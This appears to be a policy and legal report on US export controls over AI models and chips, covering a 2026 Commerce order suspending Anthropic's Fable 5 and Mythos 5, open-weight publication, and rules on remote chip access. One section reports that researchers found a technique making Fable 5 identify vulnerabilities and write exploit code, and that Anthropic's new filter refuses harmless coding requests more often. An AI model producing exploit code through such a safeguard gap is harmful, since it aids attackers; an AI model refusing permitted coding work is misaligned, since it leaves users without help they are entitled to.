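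Reports differ on how much of the restriction on Mythos 5 survived. S&P Global wrote in mid-July that Commerce had "partially reversed" the order, while Frenkel and Swanson, who saw the letter of 30 June, reported that it lifted the controls on both models. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) also records the order as terminated that day. Mythos 5 therefore no longer required a licence, but it remained hard to get because Anthropic had never offered it widely and was still working out with the government which Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would have access.

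No court ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export law and breached the company's contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion dropped the case a week after the order ended (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

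### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but did not give the facts behind it. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

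*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the flaw could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

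Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique was narrow and that the vulnerabilities Anthropic had seen were minor and already known. The company argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set by statute.

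Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. These models included Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

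Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an interest in a reassuring result. If the result is right, the order kept Americans from using a capability that anyone could already download from China. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had suspected this and asked Lutnick on 18 June whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

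The comparison does not cover everything Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A government could reasonably worry that someone who had found one gap in Fable 5's safeguards would find a wider one, which would give anyone with an account access to the full capability. But that argument needed evidence that a wider gap was likely, and the government never published any.

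### Two legal grounds for one letter

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the same section requires before it identifies such a technology.

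The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The section lets BIS require a licence for any item "subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence service in certain countries.

A rule about particular countries is an awkward basis for a ban that applied to a Canadian lawyer or a British hospital. Commerce could have argued that blocking China alone would not have kept Chinese intelligence out, because internet users can easily hide their location. That is a fair point about anonymous accounts, but it does not explain why known customers in allied countries, or Anthropic's own foreign engineers, also needed a licence.

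### Is remote access an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what counts as a "release" of technology. The Export Administration Regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 explanation that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, code or design.

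BIS had taken the same view of cloud software for years. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies rely on when they let foreign customers use software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. Congress would have little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

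The government's best reply is that repeated access to a model can transfer some of what its developer built through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. *Harvard Law Review* compares this kind of access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can work backwards from object code to the design, yet the EAR do not treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation is probably easier than working backwards from object code, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that BIS would need new rules.

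Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that an answer that helped a user build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology, because the EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. On that theory Commerce could restrict dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter covered both models entirely and every use of them, including translation and tax advice.

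The weights are much easier to bring under export controls. Rozenshtein calls them the "cleanest fit", since whoever has the file has the technology. BIS therefore has its strongest claim over the file that an open-weight developer intends to give away, but it loses that claim once the file is public.

### Published weights

Section 734.7 of the EAR removes unclassified technology and software from the regulations once someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. It lists posting on a public website as one way to do this. The exclusion covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter which of the two weights are. The exclusion also limits is-informed letters, because section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and published items are not.

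Before an American developer publishes a model's weights, BIS can require a licence to send them abroad or give a foreign employee a copy. Weights that anyone can download under Apache 2.0 are clearly published, but weights sent only to approved researchers who are barred from sharing them probably aren't.

This conflicts with the staged access that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. The weights stay unpublished during the early stages, so an American developer that follows the advice gives BIS more time to intervene. Developers should still stage access, but they should expect that the government can act before the weights are published.

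Suppose BIS learns that an American company will publish a powerful model on Friday, and sends the company an is-informed letter on Thursday. The company could argue that uploading the weights to a public site publishes them, so no controlled item crosses the border. The government would answer that the weights were controlled on Thursday, that the first foreign download is an export, and that releasing the weights to everyone does not remove the licence requirement.

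The company probably has the better reading of the EAR, which do not require permission before publishing. When BIS wanted to keep control of published files, it wrote exceptions through published regulations, as it did for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that let a machine make a gun. Blocking the publication of weights by letter would mean claiming the same power without a regulation.

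Few companies would risk testing this. A wilful violation of export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and a company that would earn nothing from a free model would have little reason to defy the order. So a letter could very likely stop a planned publication, even if a court would have struck it down later. An informal request might be enough. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI gave its next models first to a small group of approved partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary process.

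Whether a publicly funded model can be published depends on who controls its training data. A company that trains on its own data can publish once it is satisfied with the model. Genesis-Science-1 also uses material from the national laboratories, which the Department of Energy must clear first, so the department can separately veto what goes into the weights. Section 734.7 covers only unclassified information and would not protect the release of classified nuclear data that the department had missed.

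Nobody needs a licence to keep, copy or run published weights. A 750-gigabyte model takes 100 minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Lutnick's letter came three days after Fable 5's release. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, copies would have been in dozens of countries long before it arrived. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that an export control works only on something kept in one place.

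BIS would still have limited powers. If an American company fine-tunes a published model and keeps the new weights private, BIS can control them. The EAR also lets BIS restrict how Americans support foreign military intelligence agencies, even when no controlled item is involved, so it could forbid a company to help such an agency adapt a model. The agency could still download the model and adapt it without help.

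### The free-speech objection

An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with more suspicion than almost any other limit on speech. The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence before anyone could post encryption source code online. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court found the requirement unconstitutional, but it withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

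Weights are a harder case than source code. The courts in the encryption cases stressed that programmers read code to exchange ideas, and nobody reads a file of 400 billion numbers that way, so a judge might see the file mainly as a tool. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the program did. But researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and courts have treated the publication of data as speech. A developer's paper and training code would have stronger protection than the weights.

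Even under the more lenient test in *Corley*, the government would have to show that a ban served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. That would be difficult for a model no stronger than Kimi K3, which anyone can download from China, but much easier for an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Constitutional protection is therefore weakest for the most capable models, which are the ones a government is most likely to want to ban.

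According to the *Harvard Law Review*, section 734.7 is a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. American sanctions law similarly protects "informational materials", and Legion relied on that provision in its complaint. Because Legion withdrew, no judge has decided whether either protection covers an AI model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had tried to control weights through an ordinary regulation once before. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025 in the Biden administration's last week, added entry 4E091, for AI model weights, to the control list (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted weights of any size that were published in the sense of section 734.7. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one,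 since controlling them would have protected nothing.

According to Tech Policy Press, the exemption exists because copies cannot be contained once they are public. BIS also gave up little control by granting it, because no known open-weight model had come near the threshold. Llama 3.1, then the largest open-weight model from an American company, took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The rule applied to foreign developers too. Under the EAR's foreign direct product rules, BIS can claim control over items made abroad with certain American technology. The Diffusion Rule extended this to weights trained on advanced chips that fell under US controls, which at this scale meant practically every large model outside China. The terms were easier for companies based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Italy, Germany and France but not Poland, Austria or Switzerland.

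Most companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) records that two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the rule, but withdrew that submission in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the original rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

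The entry for weights remained in the regulations throughout June 2026, unenforced, although many accounts of the Anthropic order, including *Harvard Law Review*'s, treat the May 2025 announcement as its repeal. Lutnick could in principle have enforced it, but using a rule that his department had condemned as a burden on innovation would have been embarrassing. It would also have been of little use against Fable 5, because it covered weights and Anthropic's customers never received any.

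### A European model trained on American chips

Suppose that a French company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a French data centre. On 25,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at 35 per cent of their peak, this takes

2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (25,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 9.1 million seconds

or about 15 weeks. The company shares the unfinished weights with a university in Brazil, and then publishes the final version on a French website under Apache 2.0.

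| Step | Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | US practice since May 2025 | EU dual-use law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending unpublished weights to Brazil | US licence | No US licence | No licence, unless the French authorities intervene |
| Publishing the weights | No US licence | No US licence | No licence, unless the French authorities intervene |
| Running a downloaded copy abroad | No US licence | No US licence | No licence |

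The American rule mattered in the first row. Under the Diffusion Rule, a French company would have needed a US licence to send a French model to a Brazilian university, because the model was trained on chips designed by Nvidia. As long as BIS does not enforce the rule, a developer does not in practice need a US licence merely because it trained on American chips. The rule would not have covered EUROPA anyway, since its public computing allowance is at most about a sixth of the threshold.

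The French company could still accidentally bring its model under American jurisdiction. The EAR apply to everything located in the United States, whatever its origin. If the company uploaded the unpublished weights to a private folder on an American server for testers, BIS could require a licence to send them out again. Building on another company's unpublished American weights would raise the same problem. A European developer can avoid both risks by keeping its files in Europe until publication, but it would still need chips, which the United States controls directly.

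Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs the EU's exports of dual-use items, meaning civilian goods and technology with military uses. Its definition of an export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so it covers an upload more clearly than American law does. But the EU's control list has no entry specifically for AI weights. The notes to the list also exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which the regulation defines as available without restrictions on further dissemination. Copyright conditions don't count as restrictions, so weights can still qualify for the exemption if their licence requires users to credit the developer.

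Under Article 4, national authorities can tell an exporter that it needs a licence for an unlisted item because the item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Article 9 also lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security. The public-domain exemption is in the notes to the control list, not in these articles, so an authority could argue that it doesn't limit these powers. Article 4 is much easier to apply to a shipment to a known buyer than to a file on a public website, which has no particular recipient.

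In 2012 the Dutch authorities told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence before the American journal *Science* could publish his work on how bird flu might spread between mammals. He applied under protest and got it. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the requirement was lawful, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling the question. The virus was on the control list, so the government had a stronger case than it would for an AI model. Still, the dispute shows that the public-domain exemption, much like section 734.7, gives less certainty before publication than after it.

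### How much protection do open weights give?

Lutnick's letter would not have affected a hospital that was running an open-weight model on its own machines in June 2026. This is good evidence for the narrow claim that an order to the developer does not reach weights that have already been downloaded. American law also supports the claim, since section 734.7 puts published weights outside BIS's licensing authority.

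But the hospital would also have had a weaker model all along. Anthropic's customers lost the two newest models but could fall back on Opus 4.8, so for 18 days they had a model roughly as good as the best open-weight ones, and perhaps better. The episode is a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, particularly for services that must not stop, and to prepare for a cut-off that lasts longer or covers every model from one country. It is a poor argument for replacing closed models with open ones everywhere.

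Suppliers of open models saw the opportunity at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. They believe none of this was a coincidence. The advertising was surely a response to the order, but training a large model takes longer than a day or two, so the models must have been nearly ready before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

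Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response, but that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, because American customers lost access too. Even so, a ministry that depends on a foreign model loses its service whatever the motive.

Open weights protect much less against other kinds of cut-off. A ministry that runs an open model on an American company's cloud service still depends on that company, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict foreigners' access to controlled chips in the cloud. BIS can also control sales of the chips. An order issued before publication can stop a model from ever becoming open, which is a particular risk for governments that rely on the next American release.

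This last risk is the strongest reason for Europe to train its own model, but it did not prompt the EU's contest. The Commission had opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge four months before Lutnick's letter, and it announced EUROPA's victory while both of Anthropic's models were still offline. The cut-off strengthened the Commission's case for a project it had already decided to support.

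## The November 2026 chip rule: the hardware under public models

A European developer that trains its own model does not have to wait for the next American release, but it still needs chips that the United States controls. BIS changed the rules for those chips on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. As an interim final rule, it took effect at once, and BIS accepts comments until January 2027.

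The rule is aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they can't buy them. Since the United States began restricting chip sales to China in October 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing to Chinese customers. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. To close this route, BIS extended its control from the sale of a chip to its later use in any data centre outside the United States, including the public supercomputers on which European developers train their models.

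### Which data centres need a licence

Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, re-exports or hands over an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt is therefore restricted.

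The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The limit is lower for newer chips. National Law Review (2026) puts it at 334 Nvidia B200s, 223 Nvidia B300s or 574 AMD MI325Xs.

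If 758 H100s ran for a year at 35 per cent of their peak, they would deliver about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Apertus 70B needed. A Chinese company could still train a respectable model on unlicensed rented chips, but not one near the frontier. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence. BIS formally rescinded that rule in the same document, along with its unenforced control on model weights.

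BIS adds up what all restricted companies receive at one data centre, or across several that operate as a single pool, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. The rule's one exemption by purpose covers systems that only rank or recommend products and content, and excludes anything that generates text. The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, because they haven't been exported.

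BIS also reinterpreted section 744.23, which since 2023 has required a licence for chips exported "for" a restricted company. BIS now says the section has always covered data centres where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. This test has no minimum size. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS advises companies that read the section more narrowly to report their own violations.

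This reading is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS also backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently to gain this power, and that Congress has not passed it. A court might therefore strike down part of the rule, but the companies best placed to sue may be reluctant to, because they need BIS's goodwill for their next order of chips.

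### Knowing the customer's customers

A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must now find out whom the data centre serves. It has to obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including whether restricted persons own or control any of them, and be able to show those checks to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

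The duties also continue after the sale:

- The seller must tell the buyer that using the chips above the limit for restricted companies will require a licence.
- A data centre that later starts such a use needs a licence itself, even if it bought the chips years ago from someone else.
- Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions. BIS has not defined the phrase, though A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) thinks it reasonable to read it as the 12 million limit.
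- BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for particular chips, the same instrument that Lutnick used against Anthropic.

Most of this is easy for a public supercomputing centre with a few hundred vetted research projects. It is harder for a centre that also sells computing to industry, because its customers' ownership isn't always obvious. Volvo Cars is Swedish, but the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. Syngenta, the Swiss seed and pesticide company, belongs to a Chinese state group. Both are large European employers that a government would like to see using a European model.

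### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high there. It reviews applications case by case and takes into account how well the country enforces export controls. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

No licence is needed if the company receiving the chips, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports on the buyer, the type of chip and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta without a BIS licence, while an Indonesian university has to apply for one. Brazil's national AI plan of 2024 includes a supercomputer intended to be among the world's five most powerful, and its chips would need a licence. Singapore,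 whose public model starts from foreign weights, would also need a licence for its chips.

The exception makes sense for enforcement, since BIS can investigate an American company much more easily than a foreign one. But it also gives public developers in the five countries a reason to rent from American cloud companies instead of owning machines. They would then depend on American companies for computing services as well as for chips.

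Most European countries need no licence for their own use. The repeal of the worldwide Diffusion Rule helps Poland, Austria and Switzerland, which were not among its favoured allies and would have faced caps on chip imports. However, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) warns that the repeal does not broadly lift controls.

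### Does publishing weights count as supplying them?

The most awkward passage for open-weight developers is in the preamble, where BIS explains what counts as providing computing "to or for" a restricted company. A data centre can need a licence because of what an unrestricted customer does with the computing. The passage, as quoted by Holland & Knight, covers customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in training them, or are "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI (super intelligence) is the rule's term for AI, and D:5 is the group of embargoed countries.

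Under the rule's wording, a Norwegian data centre needs a licence if a French laboratory rents 2,000 H100s there to build a model for a Chinese bank under contract, but the rule doesn't apply if the laboratory does the same work in Virginia.

The licence duty applies to the chips, not to the weights. Published weights remain outside the EAR under section 734.7, so a developer needs no licence to upload them. But if publishing counts as "providing", the developer could publish its weights lawfully while the data centre that trained them broke the law.

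There is an argument for this wide reading. Chinese companies are certain to download any good open-weight model, and "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A public data centre could hardly claim not to know this, since the funding terms for a model like EUROPA promise publication from the start. BIS expressly exempted published weights in the Diffusion Rule, but the passages that lawyers quote from the new rule contain nothing similar.

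The argument against the wide reading is stronger. BIS explains the word "for" in the older control as meaning "on behalf of", and a developer that uploads a file for everyone is not acting on behalf of a Chinese company. "Providing" a model "to" a company also suggests a known recipient. The wide reading would put almost every open-weight developer that trains outside the United States under American licensing, including those in allied countries, but not American developers who train at home. It would be strange for BIS to make such a large change in half a sentence of a preamble, under an administration that encourages open models. The preamble is also not binding, although BIS will presumably follow it.

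The table below applies the wording to a developer that uses more than 12 million TPP outside the United States.

| What the developer does | Does the data centre need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Trains a model under contract for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Sends unpublished weights to a Chinese company | Yes, on the preamble's reading |
| Fine-tunes a model for Volvo Cars | Probably, because its parent is Chinese |
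| Publishes weights that anyone can download | Probably not, but the wording leaves it open |
| Publishes weights, then helps a Chinese company adapt them | Probably, if the developer uses the same computing |

It is also unclear which chips count in the third row. Suppose the developer trains its model on 1,500 chips and then uses eight of them for Volvo. The data centre is far below the limit if only those eight count, but at about twice the limit if all 1,500 do. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the test in terms of the customer's remote access, which suggests that all 1,500 count, but BIS has given no example.

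BIS could remove most of the doubt by stating in the final rule that publishing weights under section 734.7 is not "providing" them to anyone in particular. The European Commission and EuroHPC have until January to ask for this. Until BIS answers, a public data centre should treat an open release as a small legal risk and a custom project for a Chinese-owned customer as a more serious one.

### The chips in public supercomputers

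The four largest EuroHPC machines contain about 54,500 AI chips, all designed by American companies. Nvidia designed 78 per cent of the chips, which provide about 88 per cent of the processing power. The table shows each machine's capacity, calculated from 16-bit peak speeds, as a multiple of the 12 million TPP limit.

| Machine | AI chips | Designer | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | Nvidia | 32 |
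| LUMI, Finland | about 12,000 | AMD | 6 |
| MareNostrum 5, Spain | about 4,500 | Nvidia | 6 |
| Leonardo, Italy | nearly 14,000 | Nvidia | 6 |
| Domyn's Colosseum, Italy | 5,760 | Nvidia | 17 |
| One planned gigafactory | about 100,000 | not chosen | about 300, with B200s |

EUROPA's public allowance, 2.5 per cent of the four machines, comes to about 15 million TPP, which is above the limit. If Domyn used the whole year's allowance in four months, it would need about 45 million TPP. Whether publishing counts as supplying therefore matters in practice for the Commission's own model.

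Domyn would need a BIS licence once it rented about 334 of the 5,760 chips in its private cluster, or one in seventeen, to companies with Chinese parents. Its Emirati investor, G42, does not trigger the licence requirement under this test because the United Arab Emirates is not one of the embargoed countries.

European companies supply other parts of these machines. The French company Eviden built JUPITER, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, and European engineers designed the cooling and run the centres. But Nvidia also makes the high-speed network that connects the chips in all three. EuroHPC has chosen AMD chips for Alice Recoque in France, so the next large machine will widen the choice of American chip suppliers but won't add a European one.

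The planned AI gigafactories would greatly increase the purchases. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund to attract private investment in four of them, each with around 100,000 of the newest AI chips. In April it raised the number to as many as five. Five such sites would hold about nine times as many chips as the four EuroHPC machines. At $3 to $5 billion for each 100,000-chip cluster, they would cost $15 to $25 billion. Unless something changes, American chip designers will receive most of that money.

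The November rule would also affect gigafactories far more often than today's supercomputers, because gigafactories have to earn money from industry. A site with 100,000 B200s would cross the limit if restricted companies used a third of one per cent of it. The Commission would be paying for a European machine whose operator had to report on its customers to American suppliers. That may be acceptable, since Europe has its own reasons not to train models for the Chinese military, but governments should know about this duty before they sign.

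### European and other substitutes

No European company sells a chip that can replace Nvidia's or AMD's for training large models. The best-known European project is SiPearl's Rhea1, which EuroHPC chose for a separate part of JUPITER. Rhea1 is a general-purpose processor, better suited to weather models and engineering simulations than to AI training. SiPearl, a French company, licenses the design of its cores from Arm, a British company that Japan's SoftBank controls.

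Europe is closer to having its own chips for running finished models than for training them, which is harder. Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France design chips for running models. EuroHPC supports Axelera through DARE, a project to build European processors on RISC-V, an open standard for chip instructions. DARE has a budget of about €240 million over three years. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, more than a hundred times DARE's annual budget. In 2024 SoftBank bought Graphcore, the British company that once came closest to competing with Nvidia in training.

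A European chip design would not escape American law either. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use American technology. Under a rule that BIS kept in November, it can claim control over foreign chips made with that technology if they are fast enough. BIS also tightened the licensing of factories that make such chips for designers who are not approved or authorised. French and Dutch companies can qualify, but Holland & Knight notes that Israeli ones can't unless BIS has already approved them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, is building a factory in Dresden, but it will make older types of chip. Intel cancelled its plan for an advanced factory in Magdeburg in 2025.

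China's Huawei sells AI chips that can train large models, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using its Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaching US export controls, because they were probably made with American technology. A European public body that bought them instead of American chips would take on a larger political risk.

The remaining option is to buy from more than one American company, which gives a government a better price and protects it if one supplier runs short. LUMI's experience with AMD is valuable because its users have already adapted their training software to chips that don't run Nvidia's software. Buying from both companies doesn't protect a government against a US government order, which would apply to both.

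### What an open-weight model removes

A government worried about American chips may fear being unable to buy new ones, keep its installed ones working, or use a model that runs on someone else's chips. These problems develop at very different speeds, and open weights help with them to different degrees.

Customers can lose access to a running model within hours, as Anthropic's did in June. President Macron warned at the G7 summit that month of the harm if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An open-weight model removes this dependence if users run it on machines they control. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of a single server with eight B200s, so a ministry does not need a supercomputer to run one.

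If the manufacturer's support ended, installed chips would fail gradually. They don't need the manufacturer's permission to start, and the software that comes with them would keep working. Nvidia says the chips contain no remote off switch, although members of Congress have proposed that exported chips should be able to verify their location. The owner would lose new drivers, security fixes, technical support and spare parts. Faults are common in large machines. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them from hardware.

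If a supercomputer lost 5 per cent of its chips each year and could not replace them, it would still have about 86 per cent of them after three years. At 9 per cent a year, it would have about 75 per cent. A cut-off in chip supply would therefore seriously disrupt a long training run, which needs thousands of chips working together, but would have much less effect on running a finished model, which needs a few. Open weights help indirectly, because a centre with failing machines can keep serving a model that it could no longer train. The cheapest protection is a stock of spare parts and staff who can make repairs.

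The EAR add a legal risk to the mechanical one. They forbid anyone to service an item knowing that it was exported or used in breach of the rules. If BIS decided that a data centre had broken the November rule, Nvidia and its partners would have to stop supporting its machine, even in Jülich or Bologna.

Open weights help least with buying new chips. A government that fine-tunes a published model needs far fewer chips than one that trains its own, and it can use older or slower ones. It can also move open weights to another company's chips, including a future European company's, which users of a closed service can't do. But open weights don't supply the chips to train the next model. The EUROPA contest winner's weights will still work in 2035, but training a successor will require new computers because the ones that trained the original will be scrap.

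The November rule could also affect which open-weight models are available to download. Many of the best in 2026 are Chinese, and Singh reports that a former OpenAI researcher, Will DePue, claims in a post on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they can't legally buy. If he is right and BIS enforces the rule, the next Chinese models may arrive later or be weaker. That would affect national projects that had planned to build on them, even projects that buy no chips themselves.

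### Does ASML give Europe bargaining power?

The usual reply is that the United States also depends on Europe. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC needs these machines to make Nvidia's processors, and ASML relies on mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. According to this argument, if Washington cut Europe off from AI chips, Europe could stop supplying the machines used to make them.

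This is a serious argument that Europe could deter a complete and lasting embargo. Nobody could replace ASML within several years, and the American economy would suffer badly if advanced chip production stopped growing. American companies also want to sell to Europe, and in ordinary times that probably protects Europe better than any threat.

The threat has several weaknesses, though. TSMC would go on making chips with the machines it already has, just as JUPITER would go on running. Stopping deliveries would mainly hold back new factories, and the effect would take a year or more to reach Nvidia. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would do damage much sooner, but it would hurt Taiwan and South Korea before the United States. It would also cut the supply of chips to Europe, which buys from the same factories.

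Control over ASML is divided as well. The Dutch government issues its export licences, so the Commission can't use them as a bargaining tool without Dutch agreement. ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which gives Washington some control over them too. So far the pressure has come from Washington. In 2019 the Dutch government held back a licence to export one of these machines to China after American lobbying, and in 2023 it extended its controls to some older models.

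A dispute over much simpler chips shows what makes an export ban effective leverage. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers warned within weeks that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. China could block the exports on its own, the block did harm quickly, and China lost little by it. None of this would be true of a ban on ASML's exports.

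Europe therefore has some power to prevent the worst case but very little over more ordinary problems, such as a slow licence, a demand for customer lists or a letter to one data centre. A threat to halt the world's chip production over a delayed shipment to Bologna would not be credible. The Dutch government and the Commission could more plausibly use ASML's importance, and their cooperation on controls against China, to ask for a written assurance from BIS. It would say that supply and support for Europe's public supercomputers will continue, and that BIS won't treat open publication as a prohibited use. Washington would give up almost nothing by agreeing.

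## Singapore: a public model built on foreign open weights

Singapore is one of the five countries that now need American licences for advanced AI chips. It also relies on foreign companies for starting weights, while the EU and South Korea are paying to replace such weights. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for South-East Asian languages. Since 2024 it has done this mainly by further training models that Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia give away. Its record is a good test of the strongest objection to funding a new frontier model, that free foreign weights may be better and much cheaper than anything a government can pay for.

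### From its own weights to other people's

Singapore launched its National Multimodal LLM Programme in December 2023 with S$70 million (US$52 million) for two years. The National Research Foundation funds it, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. IMDA, the government's infocomm and media agency, runs the programme with AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR. The budget also pays for MERaLiON, a speech-focused model, so SEA-LION has received only part of it.

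IMDA's three aims are to train researchers and engineers, help companies build products on language models, and make AI more trustworthy, partly through a base model with regional knowledge. The government has never promised more than this. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, said that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards".

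AI Singapore trained its first models from scratch. The larger model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 980 billion tokens. South-East Asian text made up 13 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.5 per cent for Meta's Llama 2, according to Computer Weekly's *Sea-Lion explained*. Leslie Teo, who leads the project, said the team used only non-copyrighted data so that users would face no legal risk. The team had decided against fine-tuning Llama 2 because Meta had not disclosed its data sources.

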